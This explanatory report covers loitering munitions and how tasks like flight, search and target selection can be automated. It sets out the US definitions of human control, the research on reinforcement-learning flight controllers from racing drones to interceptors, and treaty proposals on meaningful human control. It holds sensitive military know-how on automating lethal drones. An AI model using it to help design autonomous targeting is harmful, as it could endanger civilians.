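# Reinforcement learning in loitering munitions and human control of lethal autonomous drones

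## What a loitering munition is and which of its tasks can be automated

A loitering munition is an armed drone that can wait over an area before it attacks by flying into a target. The warhead is inside the fuselage, so an attack destroys the aircraft, which is why journalists often call these weapons "suicide" or "kamikaze" drones. Because the weapon can wait, a soldier can launch it knowing only what kind of target it may attack, and not exactly where or when, as Bode and Watts (2023) stress in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a study of automation in 24 models. On many models the operator can also call off the strike after launch.

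Like a loitering munition, a cruise missile destroys itself on impact, but its crew normally gives it a target before launch and it flies there without waiting. Time in the air is the main difference between missiles and loitering munitions, even when both do the same job. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, an essay by the journalist Kelsey Atherton, compares two weapons that attack air-defence radars. The HARM, a homing missile, can fly for about four and a half minutes and cover about 55 miles. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles.

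A reusable armed drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper fires missiles and flies home, and it is far more expensive than a typical loitering munition. Bode and Watts give prices of about $32 million for some versions of the Reaper and $140,000 for the Hellfire missile it fires, compared with probably around $50,000 for the Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition. Better sensors and protection against jamming make some loitering munitions more expensive.

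The one-way attack drone is the weapon most similar to a loitering munition. The best-known example is the Iranian-designed Shahed. In its basic form, it flies a long distance to coordinates that its crew entered before launch and explodes there, so it does not need to wait or search for a target. Many writers still call the Shahed a loitering munition, and the distinction is even less clear when a manufacturer adds a camera and a radio link.

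### From radar hunters to infantry weapons

Engineers developed the first loitering munitions in the 1980s to attack surface-to-air missile batteries. The United States had lost more than 200 aircraft to such batteries in Vietnam, according to Brookings. Air forces had responded with "Wild Weasel" missions, in which crews provoked a battery into turning on its radar so that other aircraft could find and strike it. An uncrewed aircraft could do the same work without risking a pilot. The Harpy, from Israel Aerospace Industries, flew over an area where commanders expected mobile radars and dived on one that was transmitting.

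Better cameras, radio links and small computers then changed who used loitering munitions and what they attacked. The Switchblade 300, the Polish Warmate and the Turkish Kargu-2 are light enough for infantry and special forces, who use them in place of mortars or grenades. A Switchblade stays up for about 15 minutes, while the Harop, a larger Israeli model, can fly for six hours. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used loitering munitions to destroy Armenian air defences and could then attack tanks and other heavy equipment with little opposition. By 2023, manufacturers in as many as 24 states were producing loitering munitions.

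Both sides in Ukraine use drones on a large scale, though the available figures do not count loitering munitions separately. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, drones of all kinds fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. In October 2025, Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities.

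The change of target matters as much as the growth in numbers. An air-defence radar's transmissions reveal it, and few civilian objects resemble it. A truck or a person on foot is much harder to identify, which complicates some of the weapon's tasks but not others.

### Five tasks in one mission

A mission involves five tasks: keeping the aircraft stable, navigating, searching, choosing a target, and deciding to attack. The first two concern only the aircraft's movement, while the other three concern what it will destroy. Bode and Watts make a similar distinction between "mobility" and "targeting" functions, which they take from earlier work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

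Conventional autopilots have handled stability and navigation for decades, and a civilian camera drone shows how. Suppose a gust tips the drone five degrees to the left. Its motion sensors measure the tilt, and the autopilot subtracts that figure from the tilt the pilot has asked for. The difference is the error. The autopilot then works out a correction from three terms:

correction = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of the error

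The P term makes a larger correction when the error is larger. The I term removes a small error that persists, such as the lean from a steady wind, and the D term damps the movement so that the drone does not swing past level. This calculation repeats many times a second. A slower calculation handles navigation by comparing the drone's position with the next waypoint, a point on a route the pilot has entered, and setting the tilt or heading for the faster one to hold. Engineers set the strength of each term through calculation and test flights. None of these calculations identifies objects on the ground. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, can replace some or all of these calculations with a learned controller, a program that turns sensor readings into flight commands.

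Searching for targets needs different software. The Harpy's search was simple, because it only had to detect radar emissions. A munition with a camera needs automatic target recognition, which compares sensor data with stored descriptions of target types. In 2023 Bode and Watts judged that most such software could reliably detect only large, distinct objects such as tanks and radar installations, and that cluttered backgrounds, bad weather and decoys made it less reliable. Telling a combatant from a civilian is harder still, because a person's legal status depends on context as well as appearance. In 2026 CSIS described target recognition as routine in Ukraine, which is evidence that the software is widely used but not of how often it is wrong.

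Choosing a target means picking one of the objects found in the search. Deciding to attack it is a further step, which can come much later. An operator may choose a vehicle and then delay the attack for ten minutes until a bus has passed.

Designers can automate any of these tasks and leave the others to a person. Operators largely piloted early versions of the Switchblade 600 by hand and chose the target themselves. They gave up control only for the final dive, when the munition could follow the chosen target even if the radio link failed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that the drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, could hold their course after losing the pilot's signal and could identify and prioritise targets with onboard software, while operators still selected the final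 target groups on their screens. The Harpy's flight control is decades old, but once in the air it can search for, choose and attack targets with no human involvement. It remains unclear whether any military has used it that way.

Not every loitering munition is therefore an autonomous weapon, although the Brookings essay treats them all as such. Bode and Watts found that manufacturers advertise most existing models as requiring a person to authorise each strike. Advertising is weak evidence of what happens in combat, and Bode and Watts complain that public sources reveal little about how much control operators really have.

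It is disputed whether any drone yet performs all five tasks in combat. Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS is inconsistent within a single paper. It says nobody has fielded full autonomy on board a drone and that the V2U comes closest, but later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

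### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role in relation to a "loop" of decisions. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves. A person on the loop can only veto an attack that will otherwise go ahead, and a person out of the loop has no part in the attack after launch.

Writers define "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. On Bode and Watts's scale, a person who approves a target that the machine has found is only on the loop. To be in the loop, the person must examine the target independently or pick it from a list. This stricter usage has some merit, since agreeing to a suggestion can take much less thought than making a choice. But most people in the policy debate consider a person in the loop whenever that person's approval is required.

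The U.S. Department of Defense uses similar definitions. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are a subset of autonomous ones that let operators step in and stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

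The wording dates from January 2023. The 2012 version had "human operator" where the current text has "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, noted the deletion but also that the new text defines an operator as "a person", so the change makes little practical difference. A larger revision may follow. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with several concerns, including about any change that would limit human judgment over the use of force.

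The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons to "on the loop" and the remaining autonomous weapons to "out of the loop". The match is imperfect because the directive counts a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous if a person picked its target, even when nobody can stop it after launch. All human decisions may therefore come before launch. This makes little difference for a missile that flies for a few minutes, but a loitering munition may reach its target hours later, when the scene has changed.

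### One aircraft, three settings

A unit might launch a loitering munition to patrol ten kilometres of road for two hours and look for mobile rocket launchers. The aircraft keeps itself stable, follows its waypoints and carries target recognition software. A single setting determines what happens when the software finds a match.

| Setting | When the software finds a launcher | Human role | US category |
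|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The aircraft circles until the operator confirms the target and orders the attack | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Veto | The aircraft attacks after 20 seconds unless the operator stops it | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| None | The aircraft attacks at once | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

The airframe, flight controller and recognition software are the same in all three rows. The rows differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. If jamming cuts the radio link under the "approve" setting, the weapon cannot attack. Under the "veto" setting, the same jamming prevents the operator from stopping an attack. Unless the designers made a lost link cancel the attack, the operator is then out of the loop even though nobody chose that.

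The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril come close to this. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", and according to Just Security they can carry out a whole mission by themselves. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on every attack. The same product can fit either category, depending on how its users operate it.

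The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets, which is a test of capability, and as semi-autonomous if its users intend it to attack only targets an operator has selected, which is a test of purpose. An aircraft with the "approve" setting switched on could meet both definitions, so its category is open to argument. For the department's internal review, the directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous. A commander who judges by a single mission may classify it differently.

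A loitering munition's category also depends on how precisely the operator selected its targets before launch. It remains semi-autonomous if the operator selects a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, and leaves it to attack within that group. Selecting a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model, is not enough. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected. Long flight times make such cases more likely, so the definition, which works well for missiles, is harder to apply to weapons that loiter.

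None of this depended on how the aircraft flew. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US definitions rest on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication, so replacing the P, I and D terms with a learned controller would not change any row of the table. Bode and Watts, who want much tighter rules than Washington does, also aim their proposed ban on machine learning at targeting functions. CSIS goes further and would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to command software that assigns targets to many drones but never flies.

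Automating flight may also affect human control. Most drones depend on a continuous radio link, which CSIS calls their critical weakness. An aircraft that flies well without the link can go where no operator is able to approve or veto an attack, which gives its users a motive to automate that decision as well. Human control also requires the aircraft to do what the person decided, including breaking off an attack. The directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and an area consistent with the operator's intentions, and the flight controller has to keep the aircraft within those limits. The question is therefore whether learned flight control matters for human control over attacks, or whether only automated targeting does.

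## How reinforcement learning trains a flight controller

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a formula that scores how well the aircraft flies, rather than the formula that flies it, as they would for a conventional autopilot. A training program then finds by trial and error which commands score well. The resulting controller is usually a neural network, a calculation with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first simulated flights end in crashes. The program adjusts the weights until the flights score well.

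### The training loop

Swift is a civilian racing drone developed in Zurich. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train its controller in a simulator to fly through a series of square gates as fast as possible (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023).

Each step of a simulated flight begins with an observation, which for Swift is a list of 31 numbers describing the drone's position, speed and tilt, the location of the next gate, and the previous action. The controller uses these numbers to calculate an action, which sets the total thrust of the propellers and the speed at which the drone should rotate around each of its three axes. The simulator then calculates where that action would take the drone, allowing for its weight, motors, battery and air resistance, and the reward function scores the outcome. A flight lasts 1,500 steps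 unless the drone hits a gate or leaves the course first.

During training, the controller's commands vary slightly at random, so it tries different actions in similar situations. A second neural network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. After a batch of flights, the training program adjusts the controller's weights to make an action more likely if it brought more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it brought less. Kaufmann and colleagues used a common version of this method, proximal policy optimization, which keeps each adjustment small so that a few lucky flights cannot ruin a controller that already works. The critic is needed only for training, so only the controller goes onto the real drone.

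No one gives the controller the correct command during training, whereas image recognition software usually learns from thousands of pictures that people have labelled with the right answer.

Swift trained for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on a single workstation simulating 100 drones at once. Doing the same with real aircraft would take far longer and destroy many of them. In *Reinforcement learning reward function in unmanned aerial vehicle control tasks*, Tovarnov and Bykov (2022) call training on a real drone almost impossible because the method needs so much computation. Simulations can also run faster than real time. In *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Blimp Control*, Liu, Price and colleagues (2022) gave the controller of an unmanned airship 28 days of flying experience in about 48 hours.

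Military researchers also have reason to use simulators because data from real aircraft are scarce, expensive and often classified, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026). The disadvantage of simulators is that they differ from the real world, a problem called the simulation gap. Kaufmann and colleagues reduced this gap by recording about 50 seconds of real flight, correcting the simulator to match, and training the controller a little longer.

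### Adding up the rewards

An action can pay off late. A drone that brakes before a sharp turn loses time immediately and gains it back after the turn. Training therefore does not aim for the highest reward at the next step. It aims for the highest return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Since gusts and random variation make every flight different, the training program searches for the controller with the highest average return.

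Suppose a delivery drone has to reach a landing marker. The reward at each step is minus its distance from the marker in metres, and the discount factor is 0.9. A drone that flies directly to the marker is 3, 2, 1 and then 0 metres away, and its return is

−3 + 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × (−1) + 0.729 × 0 = −5.61

A drone that hesitates for one step is 3, 3, 2, 1 and then 0 metres away:

−3 + 0.9 × (−3) + 0.81 × (−2) + 0.729 × (−1) + 0.6561 × 0 = −8.05

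The direct flight has the higher return, so training favours it. If the critic had predicted a return of −7 from three metres away, the direct flight's return would have been 1.39 above the prediction and the hesitant flight's 1.05 below it. The update would then make the direct approach more likely and the hesitation less likely. The controller learns to fly straight and to hurry because doing so raises its return, even though the reward function contains no instruction to do either.

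The discount factor determines how far ahead the controller learns to plan. At 0.9, a reward loses half its value when delayed by about seven steps. An airship responds slowly, so Liu and colleagues used 0.999, which raises that delay to nearly 700 steps, or more than a minute at ten commands a second.

### What a reward function balances

In the landing example, a drone that crashed at the first step would receive a return of −3, which is better than the −5.61 for landing correctly. The designer therefore has to add a crash penalty of more than 2.61 points to make landing the better choice. Most reward functions for drones combine several such terms because no single term covers every aspect of good flying.

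Swift's reward function has four terms. Two reward progress towards the next gate and keeping that gate in the camera's view, which helps the drone work out its own position. The other two penalise jerky commands and collisions. The relative size of the terms determines what the controller will give up for speed. Human pilots turned to face the next gate earlier than Swift did, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift had learned to fly some turns without seeing the gate, relying on its motion sensors and other visual cues.

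The way a designer measures progress also affects the result. The delivery drone could earn a point for every metre it gains instead of losing points for every metre that remains. Without a discount, the direct and the hesitant flight would then both score 3, and training would favour neither. With a discount of 0.9, the direct flight scores 2.71 and the hesitant one 2.44, so training again favours the direct flight, but less strongly. Tovarnov and Bykov measured progress in time, rewarding the drone for reducing the shortest time in which it could reach its goal at the right speed and heading. A drone that is close to the goal but flying fast in the wrong direction therefore scores badly. With this reward, three learning algorithms learned to reach a given point in a simplified two-dimensional simulator after about 2,000 practice flights.

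### Replacing an autopilot or correcting it

A learned controller can replace a conventional autopilot or only correct its commands. Liu and colleagues took the second approach with an airship. A conventional proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller is hard to tune for their airship because it responds late to commands, its hull changes shape, and its buoyancy varies with temperature. They kept a PID controller for basic stability and trained a second controller to adjust its output. They argue that this also discourages odd behaviour. A controller trained only on the reward might, for example, fly the airship backwards, which could score well but damage the hardware.

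The method of combining the two sets of commands mattered a great deal. A learned controller that could only scale the conventional command had no effect when that command was zero. A weighted average gave it more freedom, but training on the full navigation task repeatedly produced a controller that ran the tail motor at full power and turned the airship in circles. A mixture of the two formulas worked.

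Liu and colleagues then compared three controllers in simulation: the combined one, its conventional part alone, and a separate, carefully tuned conventional controller. Each flew two routes in three wind conditions. The combined controller earned the highest total reward in all four tests with wind, but in neither test without it. This is a modest success, and the scoring favoured the combined controller because its learned part had been trained to maximise total reward. The tuned conventional controller flew more slowly and reached fewer waypoints, but it held its altitude much better.

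The airship also flew outdoors in wind of about six metres per second, roughly four times the wind speed used in training. It held its position in gusts and reached several waypoints. The conventional controller flew the same course, but the gusts came at different times, so Liu and colleagues do not treat the two flights as a comparison.

The racing drones replaced more of the conventional controller. Swift's learned controller chose the thrust and rotation, but a conventional controller still converted these into motor speeds. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second and is small enough to run on the drone's ordinary flight-control chip. "AI-controlled" can therefore mean anything from a neural network making small corrections to one fully commanding the motors.

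### A loitering munition in a simulator

At least one research group has applied the method to loitering munitions. In *Situation-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Nonlinear Mobility Control*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a controller to steer a munition around obstacles on a virtual battlefield. They built the battlefield in Unity, a program for making video games, because data from real battlefields are generally unavailable. The simulator supplied distances to nearby obstacles, and the controller changed the route in response. It performed better than controllers that flew in straight lines. In a journal version under the same title, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) report that their method performed, on average, nearly twice as well as others at an obstacle density of 50 percent. The tests took place only in the simulator.

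The study shows that reinforcement learning can produce obstacle avoidance in a simplified simulation. Beating straight-line flight is easy, though, because a controller that flies straight cannot go around an obstacle. A conventional path planner, like those that already guide warehouse robots, would have been a more informative comparison. Distances in a game engine are also exact unless the programmer adds errors, whereas smoke, dust and glare can interfere with real sensors.

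The study also provides little evidence about autonomous attack. It deals with navigation, which is only one of the five tasks in a loitering munition's mission, and a parcel drone crossing a building site would face much the same problem. Lee and colleagues did not show that their controller could fly a real aircraft, recognise a target or decide whether to strike one.

### Racing against human champions

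The best public evidence that learned controllers work outside a simulator comes from drone racing. Kaufmann and colleagues raced Swift, a learned controller, against three champion pilots on an indoor course with seven gates and a 75-metre lap. The pilots had a week to practise, and all the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Of its ten defeats, four followed a collision with the other drone, four followed a collision with a gate, and two were because it flew slower.

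Swift had some advantages unrelated to flying skill. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it had motion sensors, while the pilots had only video. But the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second. Swift did not take its opponent into account and flew as fast as it could even with a safe lead, when a human would have slowed down to avoid crashing. It also could not recover from a crash, whereas the pilots often did, and changes in lighting could make it fail.

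In April 2025, Bahnam and colleagues' drone competed in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. The organisers supplied the aircraft, chose the hall and designed the 11-gate course. They allowed one camera and no external tracking system. The drone won the tournament, beating three human world champions in a row.

The margin of victory is less clear. The published results list times of 17.18 and 16.59 seconds for the drone's first two heats, but none for its three human opponents in those heats or for either side in the final. Two of the same pilots finished other heats in 19.71 to 24.07 seconds. That suggests the drone was several seconds faster, although a pilot with a comfortable lead may not have flown at full speed.

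Bahnam and colleagues trained several controllers for the event and found that faster ones were less reliable. The fastest flew two laps in less than 17 seconds, while the most reliable took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88 percent of its 43 flights. The team finished only third in a race between four autonomous drones because its drone could not avoid the others.

Newer tests have removed some of the machines' advantages. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learned controllers trained to handle opponents raced against one another and a human pilot. The controllers started after a random delay of 50 to 250 milliseconds, to match human reaction times, and the pilot had two hours of practice on a course he already knew. The controllers flew the real drones without further adjustment after training in the simulator.

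The races took place on known courses with clearly marked gates. They show that a learned controller can fly a small aircraft at its physical limits, but a drone in combat has no mapped gates to follow.

### AI-flown fighters

Fighter tests put learned software in much larger aircraft, but fewer details of them are public. DARPA, which funds research for the US military, moved its software from simulated F-16s to a real one in under three years, according to the agency's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Defense News reported in *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) that the aircraft, an F-16 modified for experiments and called the X-62A, made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 with two pilots on board to monitor it.

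Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the X-62A fought mock dogfights against crewed F-16s. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during these fights. This is good evidence that the software could fly safely under supervision, but little evidence of how well it fought, because Kohler gives no scores. The teams also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the results come from more than one version of the controller.

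The tests left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors or face contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit that lets the pilot on board switch between human and AI control. Its programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

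Neither Kohler nor DARPA's 2026 announcement names the training method. Kohler writes of "machine learning" and DARPA of an "AI agent", terms that cover much more than reinforcement learning. In *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen*, however, Osborne reports that developers used reinforcement learning to train Centaur, software from the European company Helsing. A Gripen E fighter made three flights with Centaur in Swedish tests in May and June 2025. The software flew manoeuvres for simulated long-range combat, and on the third flight its opponent was a real Gripen D. It also cued the pilot to fire missiles, according to Breaking Defense, but the decision to fire remained with the pilot.

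### An interceptor drone in real flight

The closest published work to a flight test of a loitering munition concerns a drone that intercepts other drones. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a controller for a small propeller aircraft and tested it at an airfield in the Netherlands. The interceptor is meant to destroy Shahed-type strike drones. Like a loitering munition, such an interceptor is expendable and explodes near its target, but it targets aircraft rather than objects on the ground.

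The first tests used virtual targets, which a program inserted into the aircraft's camera feed. This tested the flying separately from the image recognition. Later tests used a second aircraft of the same model, which flew a rectangular route while its pilot tried to evade the interceptor. A person aimed the interceptor at this target by hand, confirmed that the camera had detected something, and switched on the learned controller. Both pilots took over at close range to prevent a collision.

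| Target | Attempts | Successful interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 |
| Real aircraft | 6 | 3 |

The standard for the bottom row was looser than in the moving virtual tests, where an interception meant passing within three metres. The real target's flight log was corrupted, so van Hamersveld and colleagues estimated from video that the distances were about 3, 6 and 8 metres. The true distances may have been smaller, since the pilots were breaking off and the interceptor came closer than the measured images show. There was no collision or detonation, so whether these approaches would have destroyed the target is a matter of judgement.

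The target was also much easier to catch than a Shahed. Its assumed speed was 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres per hour, while Shahed-type drones fly at over 250 kilometres per hour, according to the study. The team trained more than 120 controllers during the project and reports only on the one that succeeded in real flight, so the tests show that the method can work in the air but not how often it does.

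It is less clear whether reinforcement learning was necessary. Van Hamersveld and colleagues compared their controller with two conventional guidance methods, but only in simulation. Against targets that accelerated hard, the learned controller succeeded in 78 percent of attempts and the conventional methods in 54 and 62 percent. Against fast targets that flew straight, one of the conventional methods succeeded in 92 percent of attempts and the learned controller in 70 percent. The team had tuned the conventional autopilot by hand, so better tuning might have reduced the learned controller's advantage against accelerating targets or increased the conventional method's advantage against straight-flying ones.

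A failure on the first attempt against the real aircraft is important for the question of human control. The recognition software had detected a bird or some other aircraft, and the operators mistook it for their target and switched the controller on. The learned controller worked normally and flew towards the wrong target that the software and the operators had given it. The pilot's control stick had no effect until someone switched the controller off.

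### What fielded munitions use

These studies tested only simulated aircraft, prototypes or research aircraft, so they do not show how far loitering munitions in service use reinforcement learning. Militaries have not reported their drones doing anything that requires it. A munition that follows a chosen vehicle in its final dive needs image recognition to locate the vehicle, a guidance rule to steer towards it, and an autopilot to move the control surfaces. Engineers had all three before anyone flew a drone with a learned controller. The same combination could explain what the drones in Operation Spiderweb did without a radio link.

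The word "AI" in a brochure or news report is weak evidence that a weapon has a learned flight controller, because it often refers to the recognition software, which can work with a conventional autopilot. Some weapons are also less automated than their reputation suggests. Van Hamersveld and colleagues write that people still fly most current interceptor drones by hand during the final approach.

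Two findings suggest that learned controllers will spread. Bahnam and colleagues showed that one can run on a cheap flight-control chip, and the interceptor simulations suggest an advantage against targets that manoeuvre. That advantage matters less for munitions that attack parked launchers or slow trucks. Conventional guidance may be good enough for those targets, and it is easier to inspect.

Better evidence would have to come from a manufacturer's technical documents, procurement records or the flight computers of captured weapons. Even a captured computer might not be conclusive, because a neural network in its flight software would prove only that the controller was learned. Engineers can also train such a network to imitate recorded human flights, without a reward function.

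## The case for a treaty that requires meaningful human control

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons care much more about who decides on an attack than about how the weapon flies. They want international law to require "meaningful human control", meaning that people who understand the weapon and the situation decide on the use of force. The phrase comes from *Killer Robots*, a 2013 paper in which the British campaign group Article 36 criticised the UK government's policy.

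A minister had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire by itself, and this would be legal if its software properly applied international humanitarian law. Article 36 replied that a promise of human control means little unless the government defines such control. The group did not consider it enough for a person to set the limits of a mission, because that happens even with a fully autonomous weapon.

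Article 36 proposed that operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why an object was identified as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack through a positive action, and the people responsible must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon makes several attacks that each need fresh consideration. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that pressing a button on a computer's instruction is not meaningful control.

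By this standard, a munition that attacks unless the operator stops it within 20 seconds is unacceptable, because the attack requires no positive action from the operator. A munition that waits for approval is acceptable only if the operator has enough time and information to refuse.

Article 36 also helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has worked for a ban since 2013. In August 2026 the coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots (2026), argued that states should accept nothing less than the start of treaty negotiations.

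### Two conditions for control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one that engineers and lawmakers could use. They started from the work of the free will philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe phobia can fail to meet the first requirement, because they may see a good reason to leave the house and still be unable to, while a person who has been brainwashed fails to meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and they turn the two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

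Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Suppose a commander sends a munition over a town to destroy a mobile rocket launcher, but would not want the strike if a bus were next to it. The munition tracks that reason only if it would attack when there is no bus and hold back when there is one. A successful strike on an empty street does not show that it would hold back. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Target recognition trained on launchers in open fields might similarly depend on the fields instead of the launchers.

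The condition applies to the whole system, including its operator, so the munition does not need to recognise a bus if an operator is watching the video and can withhold approval. Designers can also simplify the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The equivalent for a munition would be to use it only where there are no buses. Flight control also matters for tracking, because a munition that keeps diving after an order to break off no longer responds to the operator's reasons.

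Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. For example, a munition's programmers might know that it sometimes mistakes crane lorries for rocket launchers, but assume that the army will check each target. The commander might accept responsibility for the strike but overestimate the software. The weapon would then be outside meaningful human control even though everyone had acted in good faith, and the result would be what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

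Meeting the two conditions does not guarantee that an attack is lawful. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law may meet both, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open whether highly autonomous weapons could one day meet the conditions, given better technology, training and limits on their use. Article 36 is stricter and requires "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack".

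### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes international humanitarian law, has called for new rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. Its current proposal, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest.

One ban would cover weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. International humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that users cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that using an unpredictable weapon is like firing without seeing the target.

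It is unclear how much machine learning this ban would affect. In its legal analysis, the ICRC is particularly concerned about software that can change how it functions after an attack has begun. But its proposed rules describe weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable, without limiting this to software that changes during an attack. A recognition network or flight controller that is trained in advance and does not learn in flight avoids the narrower concern, but perhaps not the wider one.

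Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is not autonomous just because it navigates by itself, so the ICRC's proposal would not cover a munition with a learned flight controller whose operator selects every target. If the munition selects its own targets, the flight controller becomes relevant because it affects the accuracy of the strike, which is one of the factors the ICRC uses to determine whether a weapon is indiscriminate.

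The other ban would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or unconscious, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to fire it. The ICRC compares this ban to the 1997 landmine treaty, which banned mines that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles.

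The ICRC believes rigorous legal reviews under existing law should already produce many of these limits, but it wants a treaty because states disagree about what that law requires. The NGO Article 36 made a similar point to the UK government in 2013. It argued that if the government thought fully autonomous weapons were already illegal, it should support a treaty making that explicit, and that if the government thought they were legal, that was another reason to have a treaty.

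The ICRC considers bans most successful when states adopt them before any army has fielded the weapon, as they did with blinding lasers. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. The ICRC (2026) therefore regretted that states did not agree on a clear mandate to negotiate at the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which they discuss autonomous weapons.

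### An hour over a town

Suppose a munition waits for an hour over a town and will attack without human approval if its software finds a target. The table shows how each proposed rule would apply to that flight.

| Proposed rule | What it would mean for the munition |
|---|---|
| Users must be able to understand, predict and explain its effects | The commander must know what could trigger a strike during the hour, and how weather, decoys and jamming could affect it |
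| It may not target people | It may not search for people, even soldiers |
| It may target only objects that are military by nature | It may search for tanks and rocket launchers, but not for a pickup truck that soldiers have borrowed or a hotel where they are sleeping |
| Limits on time and area | The hour and the search area must be small enough for the commander to foresee how conditions may change |
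| Limits on the number of strikes | One munition can strike only once, so this matters mainly for swarms |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | It may not fly this mission over an inhabited town |
| Supervision | An operator must be able to watch it and stop it in time, as far as feasible |

The ICRC wants limits on the time and area in which an autonomous weapon can operate, though it does not set a maximum for either. In its view, an attack by such a weapon begins when a person activates it, so the commander must judge in advance whether every strike that could follow would be lawful. If a munition arrives at half past two and a school closes at three, a street that was empty at launch may be full of children when a target, such as a rocket launcher, drives down it. A longer wait or a larger area allows more changes of this kind.

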